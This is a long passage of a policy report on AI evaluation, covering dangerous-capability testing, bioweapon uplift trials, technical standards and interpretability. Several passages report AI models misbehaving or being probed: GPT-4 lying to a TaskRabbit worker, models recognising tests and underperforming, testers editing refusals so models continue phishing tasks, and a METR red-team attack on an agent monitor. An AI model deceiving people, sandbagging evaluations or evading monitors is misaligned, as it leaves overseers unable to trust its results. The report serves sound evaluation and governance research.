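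| Trials, all failures | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of a success in 100 further tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

After ten clean trials, a model could still have a success rate of one in four. The last column matters because an attacker can often retry, and a model that copied itself could make many attempts. Apollo suggested that a mature test might support a claim such as "less likely than 1 in 10000 under normal use conditions". By this formula, that takes about 30,000 trials without a safety failure. A computer can easily ask that many quiz questions, but people could not realistically supervise that many phishing attacks of a hundred steps each.

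The bound for a single trial is 95 per cent, so one failure is almost no evidence of how often a model would fail. Kinniment and colleagues gave each agent only one attempt at each task. Their conclusion has more support than one attempt per task would suggest, because the agents failed on many different tasks and the transcripts show how badly they went wrong. But it depends on the testers' judgement of those transcripts, not on a measured success rate.

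Running each task 300 times would not have fixed this on its own. Kinniment and colleagues set the models' "temperature" to zero, which makes a model pick its likeliest next word every time, because they wanted other people to be able to reproduce the behaviour. At that setting, repeated runs come out nearly the same, and 300 of them are closer to one trial than to 300 independent ones. A higher temperature gives more varied runs, at some cost to reproducibility. (Their results did survive one check of a different kind. The writer of *Reproducing ARC Evals’ recent report on language model agents* built a separate agent and reported reproducing them.)

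Even with independent trials, the bound holds only for the model, prompt, tools and task that the tester used. If the prompt is bad, 30,000 failed trials show only that the model rarely succeeds with that prompt, and it might still succeed with a better one. The formula accounts for chance but not for poor elicitation, which was the bigger problem in 2023.

### Pass marks, access and hidden ability

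Nobody had agreed on a pass mark either. Kinniment and colleagues judged their agents "far from" being able to replicate, which reasonably describes the result but doesn't give a regulator a threshold to enforce. Apollo considers a field "ready for law" only when people broadly agree on the techniques and have defined the consequences of any particular result. In early 2023, people had done neither for replication. But there was a detailed procedure that somebody had tried on real models, so this test was further along than most of what Congress was hearing about.

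It is easier to base a law on a model's success at a dangerous task than on its failure. If the model succeeds once under supervision, nobody needs to ask whether the prompt was good enough. Companies later built voluntary policies on this idea, promising to pause training or tighten security if a model crossed a stated threshold. But a model may already be dangerous by the time it passes a test hard enough to prove it, and Kinniment and colleagues thought that their easier tasks gave little assurance about the next generation of models, meaning those with roughly a hundred times more effective compute. They wanted testers to check models partway through training, when only the developer has them.

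That left outsiders dependent on the company's goodwill. ARC got the access OpenAI chose to give it, and METR said it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. The main thing missing was fine-tuning access. Inspecting a model's internal computations raises separate problems that auditors had barely begun to face.

A model can also fail a test that it is able to pass, most simply by refusing. GPT-4 and Claude often declined to do parts of the replication tasks, so the human overseers edited sentences such as "I cannot complete this task" into "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the model continue. They did this ten times in the phishing run. They wanted to know what the model could do, because a thief with a copy of the weights could train the refusals away. A regulator who cares only about a chatbot that stays on the company's servers might prefer to leave the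 refusals in. Testing with and without refusals can give opposite results for the same model, so a rule has to specify which test it relies on.

Refusals are visible in a transcript, but a model might also recognise a test and perform worse on it, or behave better, without leaving any sign there. This was mostly a theoretical worry in early 2023. By 2025, Open Philanthropy was asking how easily somebody could train a model to do badly on a dangerous-capability test in a way that was hard to detect, and whether fine-tuning could reliably bring the hidden ability back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* described the problem as having arrived, since models were more often distinguishing tests from real use. Yarin Gal, in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, proposes that testers should always assume an adversarial setting. He learned this from running a public competition, where he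 kept looking for ways entrants could inflate their safety scores without building anything safer. More trials don't help, because a model that recognises the test will recognise it every time.

### Tests for biological weapons

Altman and the executive order both singled out biological weapons, but the tests available in March 2023 were limited. OpenAI's red teamers compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on a set of questions and found that GPT-4 shortened some research by several hours without loss of accuracy. They also found many of its answers too vague or inaccurate to use. OpenAI did not claim that the test measured how likely anyone was to build a weapon, and the system card gives no sample size or pass mark.

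The think tank RAND ran something closer to an experiment that summer. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had teams of three play malicious groups planning an attack. The four scenarios included a doomsday cult and a private military company. In each, one team had only the internet, and two others also had one of two unnamed chatbots. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

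Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the written plans from 1 to 9. RAND combined the biological and operational scores with a geometric mean, so a plan that was strong on one and very weak on the other got a low score overall. The chatbot teams averaged 3.30 and the internet-only teams 3.52 (p = 0.64 for the difference), and no plan was good enough to carry out.

This is weak evidence that the chatbots were harmless, because it compares only eight teams with four. The published figures imply a 95 per cent interval from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better with a chatbot, and an extra 0.8 points on a baseline of 3.5 would be a sizeable improvement. Scores varied far more among three additional teams with different skills. Two with little knowledge of biology or chatbots scored 2.12 and 1.25. A team skilled at getting around chatbot safeguards scored 5.24, the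 highest of all 15. It did so mostly by reading the scientific literature, and it skipped a review stage that had lowered everyone else's marks. Mouton and colleagues accepted that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot, and wanted more teams next time.

One of the chatbots also refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. RAND, unlike METR, had therefore tested the models with their safeguards on. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) objected that RAND's public conclusion that such models do not increase the risk of an attack may have gone further than a study of planning could support. Mouton and colleagues had said that they did not measure how far the models were from being useful.

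They also disagreed that everyone should run the same test. Real attackers are inventive, they argued, and too much standardisation produces "brittle solutions" that work only against a short list of expected threats. That is a good argument about attackers, but a regulator that changes the scenarios every time will struggle to show that it treated two companies equally. A partial answer is to fix the scoring and the number of teams while keeping the scenarios secret and changing them often.

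OpenAI published a larger study the same month. It gave written tasks to 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. All of them could use the internet, and some could also use GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored slightly higher on average, but the differences were not statistically significant. Both studies tested what people could write down, but growing cells or assembling a virus also takes manual skill and a lot of troubleshooting. In July 2024, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory began assessing how well GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, could help people with standard laboratory tasks (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024, *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*).

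A large public trial in a real laboratory did not happen until the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, the participants tried to teach themselves the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to order. The researchers registered their main measure of success in advance, and those judging the results did not know who had used AI.

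Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). 68.8 per cent of the AI group and 55.3 per cent of the others succeeded at growing cells, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

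The trial tested whether models help beginners complete the work, which no benchmark could measure. Models were already beating experts on written biology tests, but this had not enabled beginners to complete the work. The models often got genetic sequences and reagents wrong, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. However, only nine of the 153 participants finished the core tasks, so the comparison had little statistical power, and a modest benefit fits the data better than none. The trial also measured what beginners got from the models after four hours of training, and a skilled user might get much more.

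The executive order had left "substantially" undefined, so nobody could say whether a factor of 1.4 would count. The range around that estimate also runs from a hindrance to more than a doubling. The results came out in February 2026, almost three years after GPT-4's release and about six months after the last session, and by then the companies had newer models. A regulator can't hold every release for a trial like this, but could realistically use one to check whether cheaper tests predict anything. On this evidence, the written biology tests of 2025 predicted rather little about what beginners could do.

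### The call for a science of evals

In its essay of 22 January 2024, published the same month as the RAND study, Apollo argued that tests of dangerous capabilities were "much more an art than a science" and compared them with aviation. In the early twentieth century, pioneers were mainly trying to get aircraft to fly. The industry settled on basic norms from about 1920 to 1950, and its safety standards were backed by statistics and detailed regulation only after about 1960. Apollo put dangerous-capability testing near the start of this sequence. It wanted researchers to work out what each test really measures, how much of a model's possible input it covers, whether a rerun gives the same result, and how well results predict the behaviour of later models.

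In the LessWrong discussion of *We Need a Science of Evals*, one commenter worried that people would take it as a call for standard numbers to show to "serious people", when the underlying problem was that nobody could predict much about AI systems. Apollo answered that tests have two purposes, to show that a model can do something and to help estimate the most it could do. The commenter still had a point, because two testers following a standard procedure could agree on a number and both be wrong about what it meant.

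People who had worked on AI evaluation for years had a different complaint. The *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024), a newsletter for that field, applauded the initiative but added comments on "culture, history, and reinventing the wheel". Apollo's essay does credit research on bias and fairness with new testing techniques, voluntary documentation standards and frameworks for audits, and it lists many older benchmarks. But it presents the science as something still to build, although psychologists and measurement specialists had spent decades on questions such as whether an exam measures what its name suggests. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) discusses approaches from the cognitive sciences and the difficulties of applying them to general-purpose AI.

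AI safety researchers and established evaluation researchers had reason to want each other's help. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) found separate communities working in isolation, using conflicting terms and overlooking each other's contributions. Newcomers from AI safety drew attention to specific threats, such as replication, that older benchmarks had never covered. The established researchers knew how to tell a good measurement from a bad one. Closer contact before 2023 might have saved the safety field some time on prompt sensitivity and statistics, but it would not have produced a ready-made test for bioweapons assistance, because the older field didn't have one either.

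The vocabulary was unsettled too. While NIST was preparing the guidance Biden had ordered, Apollo Research told it that there were few authoritative definitions of an evaluation, a red-teaming exercise or a benchmark, a gap that also held up technical standards.

Weidinger and colleagues drew on the history of other industries. Work on car safety first focused on bad drivers, then on how well a car protects its occupants in a crash, and later on pedestrians and cyclists as well. Each change required new tests, and agencies with the money and authority to run them. Drug regulators also collect reports of harm after a product goes on sale, because trials miss some harms. AI had few comparable tests, agencies or reporting systems. By the end of 2023, fewer than 6 per cent of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system, although the bioweapons question depends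 on that interaction. Testing had also become more expensive. Running one broad set of benchmarks on 30 models in 2022 took $38,000 in fees and 20,000 hours of computing on advanced chips, even though two companies waived their charges.

### Testing in 2025 and 2026

Two years after GPT-4, Open Philanthropy concluded that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role governments and companies expected them to play. It was inviting applications for grants of $0.2 million to $5 million, which gave it a reason to emphasise the gaps, but it had also funded some of the best tests available, so it was partly criticising its own results. It thought existing benchmarks were too easy or too far removed from catastrophic risks, the science behind them was underdeveloped, and outside testers had too little access to models. It expected access to get harder as companies tightened security.

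By then, the British and American safety institutes had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, using tasks from METR and two newer benchmarks, LAB-Bench for biology and Cybench for hacking. The British institute had also released free software for running evaluations. No government could have done any of this in early 2023.

The tests soon became too easy, though. A later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched or beat humans in two of the five LAB-Bench categories that Open Philanthropy looked at. Once models pass an easy test, it can no longer rule out a risk, but passing doesn't show that they are dangerous either. Open Philanthropy therefore wanted tests that could "rule in" a risk, with tasks that take world-class experts days or longer. Those tests cost more to build, and few people are qualified to mark them. By early 2026 marking had become a research problem.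 The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes new methods for estimating how reliable human and AI judges are.

METR, meanwhile, had taken on work that looks less like an exam. It published reviews of Anthropic's own reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, one in October 2025 and another, on Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026. One of its staff also spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities. This is much deeper access than ARC had to GPT-4. Such work gives a regulator an expert's opinion of a company's safety case, which an official can question and weigh, but not the score that the drafters of 2024 had hoped to write into law.

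## Were there technical standards for a rule to point to?

A law that refers to a technical standard sets an aim, such as that a machine must be safe to operate, and the standard sets out how to meet it. A manufacturer can then offer the fact that it followed the standard as evidence that it has complied with the law.

The European Union has a formal process for linking laws to technical standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act explains that officials check each finished standard against the law and, if it matches, list it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed (or "harmonised") standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators treat its product as lawful unless they have evidence that it isn't. A company can ignore the standard, but then it has to show in another way that it meets the law.

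*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) describes how the US Department of Defense can cite a standard when it invites bids for software, put it in the contract, and judge the contractor's work against it. World Trade Organization members that regulate a product are generally supposed to use an international standard if a suitable one exists. Following a standard can also help a company defend itself in court or get cheaper insurance.

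### Who writes them, and what they cover

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have run a joint committee on digital technology since 1987. It has produced about 3,000 standards, including the JPEG image format, and its subcommittee SC 42 works on AI. The IEEE, the engineers' association behind the Wi-Fi standard, has its own series of AI standards. Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards for EU law.

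Standards are drafted by volunteer experts, most of whom work for the industry concerned. They aim for consensus, which doesn't have to be unanimous, and must argue on technical grounds, so Cihon thought a single well-informed researcher could have a lot of influence. The process is slow. The IEEE began its AI series in 2016, and in 2019 even the most advanced drafts needed about another year. CEN and CENELEC took 38 months to adopt their first standard for the AI Act.

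Product standards set things like the dimensions of a shipping container or the method for measuring the accuracy of a face recognition system, while management standards describe an organisation's procedures and responsibilities. The best-known environmental management standard, ISO 14001, had more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries in 2017. Certification can cost over $100,000 per site, which companies pay to improve their reputation with regulators. A certificate shows that a factory manages its pollution in an orderly way, but the factory may still pollute heavily. Similarly, a management standard for AI can require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities, but a regulator also needs a measurement standard that specifies how to run the test.

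### What a developer could have followed in 2023

The best-known document in early 2023 was NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. It groups its advice under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and applies as much to a bank's credit-scoring tool as to a chatbot. In April, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) called standards the "logical next step" after NIST's framework and the other policy documents of that spring.

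If Congress had required every developer of a frontier model to follow NIST's framework from May 2023, a company training a successor to GPT-4 would have had to evaluate the model's safety, but it could have chosen the tests. It might have used the Alignment Research Center's replication tasks, a set of chemistry questions, or tests of its own. The framework also set no pass mark, because NIST left each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate.

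The company would also have had to assess its security and document the results. The framework doesn't specify whether a model's weights should be safe from a lone hacker or from a foreign intelligence service, and those two levels of security differ greatly in cost. The company would have needed a process for tracking incidents, but it would have had to guess whether GPT-4's lie to the TaskRabbit worker counted as one and whether to tell anyone in government. Even a careless company could have truthfully claimed to be following the framework.

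ISO and IEC published a management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. BSI (2026), Britain's national standards body, later compared it with the quality-management duties in the AI Act. BSI found that, for design and testing, the standard set requirements for a company's processes and listed controls the company could choose from. It found nothing in the standard about reporting serious incidents to the authorities. BSI was introducing a newer standard at the time, so it had a reason to point out gaps in the old one, but the NIST framework had the same gaps.

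An auditor in 2023 could use general standards for checking whether an organisation conforms to a specification. Apollo Research pointed these standards out to NIST, but expected "auditing" to mean something rather different for frontier models than for other AI products.

### Cihon's report and the response

In his April 2019 report, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Cihon had already predicted which standards would be missing. He expected companies to write the ones that let products work together, because those enlarge the market. A safety standard for basic research imposes costs on its adopters, and their customers don't ask for it, so he thought one was unlikely to appear without a concerted effort by the AI community.

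He found little sign of that effort. ISO's work mainly served market efficiency and the IEEE's mainly addressed ethics. Among the leading AI organisations, only Google and Microsoft belonged to the American committee that fed into SC 42, and none belonged to its British equivalent.

He advised AI companies to hire or borrow people who understood standards bodies, and researchers to join their national committees, which appoint the experts who write SC 42's drafts. Joining an IEEE working group took little more than an email. He pointed to an IEEE project on fail-safe design that was meant to include procedures for testing whether a system fails safely. He said researchers could also draft a standard themselves and hand it to an international body later.

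When NIST asked for comments on a federal plan for AI standards, the Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity sent a joint reply with researchers from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. CHAI, an AI safety research centre at Berkeley, recommended Cihon's report to NIST. But commenting on a plan takes much less work than sitting on a drafting committee for three years.

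Wider interest developed slowly. The Oxford Commission on AI & Good Governance's *Harmonising Artificial Intelligence* (2021) noted that the draft AI Act's reliance on technical standards had so far prompted little academic debate. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) still cited Cihon's description of where the international work was concentrated, and added that calls for frontier safety standards often left the meaning of "standards" unclear. This suggests that the field had not agreed on a list of standards it wanted. It doesn't prove that nobody took Cihon's advice, since people can sit on committees for years without publishing anything about it.

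The timing would have been difficult in any case. If a standard takes three years or more, a committee would have had to begin by about early 2020 to finish before GPT-4 came out. The most talked-about language model in 2019 was GPT-2, which was far too weak to try out a bioweapons test on. A committee could still have worked on securing model weights, defining an incident, or standardizing the vocabulary of testing, none of which required a dangerous model to study.

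### Rules that outran the methods

Governments wrote rules before the standards existed. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Biden's executive order relied on NIST guidance that did not exist yet.

Two papers from 2024 compare demands like these with the methods available. In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) reviewed official texts from the EU, the United States and China and found gaps at every stage of a model's life. The AI Act calls for training data with suitable statistical properties and for attention to bias, but researchers have no generally accepted way to turn fairness into a technical requirement. Both the EU and the United States required developers to report large training runs, but regulators had no way to verify whether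 someone was training a large model. No evaluations existed for many of the risks that developers were supposed to assess.

The executive order also required companies to report how they protected their model weights. Researchers had suggested watermarking models, so that a leaked copy could be traced to whoever released it, and building models that destroy themselves, but neither idea was ready for use. Chinese rules required providers of recommendation algorithms to promote "mainstream values" and stop negative information, but no training method could guarantee that a model would always do so.

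Reuel and colleagues were equally worried about the shortage of technical experts in government. In the United States, fewer than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs went into government, while more than 65 per cent went to private companies. Regulators often rely on standards bodies to make up for missing expertise, but these bodies depend heavily on the companies that will have to obey the rules. That dependence matters little for standards that let devices connect, since everybody wants that, but it matters more when a standard determines how much a company must spend on safety.

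In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues examined four popular proposals for regulating AI in the United States. For each, they asked whether the necessary technical methods existed and whether any part of government could carry it out.

| Proposal | Technical problem | Institutional problem |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Companies may be unable to collect the information | Agencies need experts who can decide what to ask for and check the answers |
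| Registration | The criteria for registering may not track risk | Too many registrations, evasion, and poor coordination between agencies |
| Licensing | It is hard to set standards that hold across all of a model's uses | Supervision and enforcement |
| Auditing | Uniform criteria that an auditor can apply are hard to find | Auditors may not be independent |

They concluded that no federal agency was well placed or funded to audit AI systems. They also found no technical consensus, and no clear path to one, on the standards and metrics officials would need to check for qualities like "trustworthy". Some demands had several problems at once. For example, a rule could require every AI system to explain its predictions, but explanation methods struggle with modern models, experts disagree about which method to use, and complying might make the systems less accurate.

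Guha and colleagues also doubted that some of the rules addressed the right problem. A much-reported exercise at MIT had found that chatbots could point students towards pandemic viruses, but Guha and colleagues found much the same pointers by browsing Wikipedia. They suggested that controls on laboratories and suppliers might do more against biological weapons than licensing language models. That was a reasonable reading of the models of 2023, but it is weak evidence about later ones. They advised against a new AI super-agency and favoured government oversight of private auditors and a system for reporting harmful events, though even that system would need somebody to define which events count.

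### How the EU coped without them

The EU's AI law depends on technical standards that were not ready on time. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that in May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, by April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline. The Commission updated the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed.

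In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called an exceptional package of measures. A small group of experts already involved would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The law firm CMS reported that several members of the technical committee thought the shortcuts could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

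The first standard, EN 18286, followed in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management system for organisations that provide AI systems, so it is another standard for running an organisation. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. The other standards were still in development that month.

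By then an amending EU regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the standards were missing. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), rules for uses such as employment, education and law enforcement will apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and rules for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028.

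The EU did not postpone its duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, although the Commission had not requested standards for them by October 2026. The EU instead directs developers to a Code of Practice for practical guidance on how to comply. European Parliament Research notes that the Commission presents the Code as comparable to harmonised standards, but following it does not give a developer the presumption of conformity that harmonised standards provide.

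The Code also needs interpreting. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers just one of its commitments, on who inside a company is responsible for severe risks. Developers must assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. They must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report, which came more than a year after the duties began to apply, analyses the wording and adds a detailed checklist. This part of the Code is about management, for which other industries offered plenty of models to copy.

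There is now also a dispute over who writes the standards. Researchers preparing a report on the process asked the Commission about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on the drafting committee, according to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In November 2026, she asked the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

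### Would early standards have done harm?

A committee standardising dangerous-capability tests in 2023 would have had to choose from those available then, and some of its choices would have proved poor. Written biology tests, for example, turned out to predict little about what beginners could do. If one of those tests had become a harmonised standard, a developer could have claimed the presumption of conformity for a model that nobody had examined properly. The regulator would then have had to prove that the official test was wrong. Companies that had paid to comply would also have had a reason to resist a better test.

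Cihon's partial answer was that ISO and the IEEE have formal procedures for revising standards as technology improves. But ISO normally reviews a standard every five years, and a revision has to go through a committee again. That may be fast enough for rules on record-keeping, but it is far too slow for a set of test questions that models can master in a year or two. The complaints about CEN and CENELEC's shortcuts suggest that hurrying a committee causes other problems.

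The objection is therefore a good argument against fixing particular tests and pass marks, but a much weaker one against standardising how testers work. Apollo Research described such a procedure to NIST in its comments on the executive order. Testers would define the threat and ask outsiders to criticise the definition, then build varied scenarios that share only the behaviour of interest. They would reword the prompts, repeat the runs, report how much the results varied, and look for other explanations. Apollo had done this in its own research on deception. It gave a model a private scratchpad for its reasoning, then ran the experiment again without it in case the scratchpad itself had prompted the model to play a deceptive character.

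That procedure doesn't depend on a particular model or list of questions, so it would have needed less revision as models improved. A 2023 law could have used a standard like this to require companies to report their tests in a form that officials could compare. The pass marks could have been set later, once there was evidence to base them on.

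## Could interpretability support an audit?

In his June 2023 speech, Chuck Schumer made explainability one of the pillars of his AI framework and called it perhaps the most important issue. He thought users should be able to ask why a system gave an unexpected answer and get a reply anyone could understand. But according to the text that Senate Democrats published, he didn't want to force companies to reveal their algorithms, which he considered valuable intellectual property. He asked companies and experts to find a way to explain the answers without exposing the algorithms.

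Researchers already had explanation tools for simpler systems. TIME reported that week that a tool could show a rejected loan applicant which factors had counted most, although a second tool might give a different factor for the same decision. Janet Haven and Sorelle Friedler were more hopeful in Haverford College's op-ed *The Senate doesn't need to start from scratch on AI legislation*. They argued that existing work could point Congress towards best practices.

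The tools for simpler systems failed on chatbots. The obvious alternative is to ask a chatbot for its reasons, and researchers from New York University, Cohere and Anthropic tried this on two models. One question described a Christian and a Muslim who both fled the scene of a bombing, and asked who had probably planted the bomb. The models tended to answer "Muslim" without mentioning social bias in their explanations. These explanations would have satisfied a law that required only a simple explanation.

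Sara Hooker, who ran Cohere's non-profit research lab, told TIME that a legal duty to explain would either stifle innovation or go unenforced. R Street's *The Schumer AI Framework and the Future of Emerging Tech Policymaking* also warned of delays and compliance costs if models had to be perfectly explainable before launch.

An auditor needs more from interpretability than a user does. A useful finding would concern a specific property of a full-size model, such as whether it can tell a safety test from real use. It would have known rates of misses and false alarms, and a second auditor could reproduce it. Behavioural tests are unreliable for this property, and the hope was that interpretability would let auditors check the model's computation directly.

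### How GPT-2 completes one kind of sentence

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, researchers at Redwood Research had just published one of the most detailed explanations of a language model's behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) explains how GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

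GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. An attention head is a component that moves information from one word's position to another's. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of these 144 heads did most of the work, in three main steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has already appeared and pass on its earlier position.
2. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the last group of heads away from "John".
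3. The last group, the "name movers", copy the remaining name to the output.

They traced this circuit backwards from the output. The model gives every possible next word a score, and on average the right name scored 3.56 higher than the wrong one, which makes it about 35 times as likely. They swapped each head's signal along one route for the signal from a sentence with three unrelated names, then measured how far the right name's lead fell. They then disabled every attention head outside the circuit by fixing its output at its average over the three-name sentences. The lead fell to 3.10, so the circuit reproduced 87 per cent of the model's performance.

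The 87 per cent is impressive for a hand-built explanation, but it covers only part of the model. Between its attention layers, GPT-2 has blocks of ordinary neurons, which the researchers left switched on and didn't study in detail. When they disabled every block after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

When they also removed the name movers, performance dropped by only 5 per cent, because other heads that normally did something else took over. A simpler circuit without these backup heads scored about as well as the full one on the main test, so a good score did not show that the explanation was complete. In a harder test, they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the whole model and looked for the sets that made the two differ most. The worst difference was 3.09, nearly as large as the original gap between the names. An auditor who found and disabled the parts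 responsible for a dangerous ability could not assume that the ability had gone.

The circuit helped the researchers predict a weakness. Since the model relies on spotting the repeated name, they wrote passages that repeated both names. The model then preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. The researchers admitted that somebody could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

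Miller, Chughtai and Saunders remeasured the same circuit with small changes to the method in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). Disabling connections between components instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. In the version closest to the original hypothesis, the median was well over 100 per cent, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Disabling heads at every word, rather than only at the positions outside the circuit, lowered the score. Scores for individual sentences also varied greatly, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many of the sentences.

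Two careful auditors could therefore have reported very different percentages for one circuit, partly because they could disagree about what needs explaining. Miller and colleagues point out that some methods test only how the model picks between two names, while others also test how it determines that a name should come next. A technical standard could specify what to test, but the circuit would still get some sentences wrong.

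GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4, but its 2020 predecessor, GPT-3, had 175 billion, about 1,400 times as many as GPT-2 small. The task was also far simpler than anything on an auditor's list. The researchers generated their sentences from 15 templates, each with a one-word answer. Helping someone make a biological weapon involves many kinds of knowledge and has no single right answer to score.

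### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The neurons that the circuit study left aside are hard to explain because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts, or "features", than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

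The activity of a model with two neurons can be plotted as a point on a graph. Three features could share that graph as arrows 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, the direction of the point shows which one. If two are active at once, their arrows add together and the result is ambiguous. Most concepts are absent from most text, so a model can fit in many features with few clashes. But somebody who looks at one neuron sees a mixture of all the features that use it.

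A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that researchers train to separate the mixture. It takes the activity of a layer, x, works out the strength f of each feature, and uses those strengths to rebuild x:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is the combination of neurons for one feature, and b is a constant. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activity and the total strength of the features. The second penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so any piece of text activates only a few features. A person can then try to name a feature by looking at the text that activates it.

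Bricken and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, tried this on a model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They focused on a version of the autoencoder with 4,096 features, of which 460 were inactive or too rarely active to study. One of the others responded to DNA sequences, and another to Hebrew. One of the researchers scored a sample of features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not even guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, and any score above 8 counted as quite interpretable.

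When the researchers replaced the layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, the model kept 79 per cent of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides. This figure measures how well the autoencoder copies the layer, so it doesn't show how well people understand the layer. A stricter test would be to predict each feature's strength from its written description alone. The researchers estimated that this would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for one passage of 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words) if the autoencoder had 100,000 features.

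The results were moderately repeatable. In a second model, trained from a different random start, the closest match to a typical feature had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. But the list of features depended on the size of the autoencoder. An autoencoder with 512 features had one that responded to base64, a way of encoding files as text, while one with 4,096 features had three. Two auditors who chose different sizes would therefore get different lists.

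The Senate forum on explainability met on 29 November 2023, eight weeks after Anthropic published its one-layer result. Nicol Turner Lee's *Making AI more explainable to protect the public* (2023) was a written statement for the forum, dated the same day. Nobody yet had a procedure that an auditor could follow to conduct an interpretability audit of a model like GPT-4.

### Getting inside the model

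Outsiders would also have needed access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, found that voluntary outside audits of the leading models had, as far as the public knew, relied on queries and limited documents such as model cards. They set out what an auditor could do with more:

| Access | What the auditor can see or do | Methods it makes possible |
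|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Test questions and attacks that use only queries |
| Grey-box | See some internal information, such as the probability of each next word | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | Inspect weights and internal activity, and fine-tune the model | Interpretability, stronger automated attacks, and searches for hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | See code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results | Tracing a fault to a dataset or a decision |

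Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can prove that a model doesn't have a given fault. A developer that knows the questions can also train the model to answer them correctly without fixing the underlying problem.

Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user. An auditor may suspect that a chatbot changes its answers when users mention that they are conservative or liberal. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect examples, but white-box access also lets them train a classifier on the model's internal activity to predict the user's politics. If no classifier succeeds, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics and so can't be adjusting its answers to them.

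A classifier's failure to find information in a model is better evidence than many polite conversations, but like a failed capability test, it is inconclusive, because a better classifier might have succeeded. A success would also be ambiguous, because a model can contain information without using it. The paper acknowledges that such methods are imperfect.

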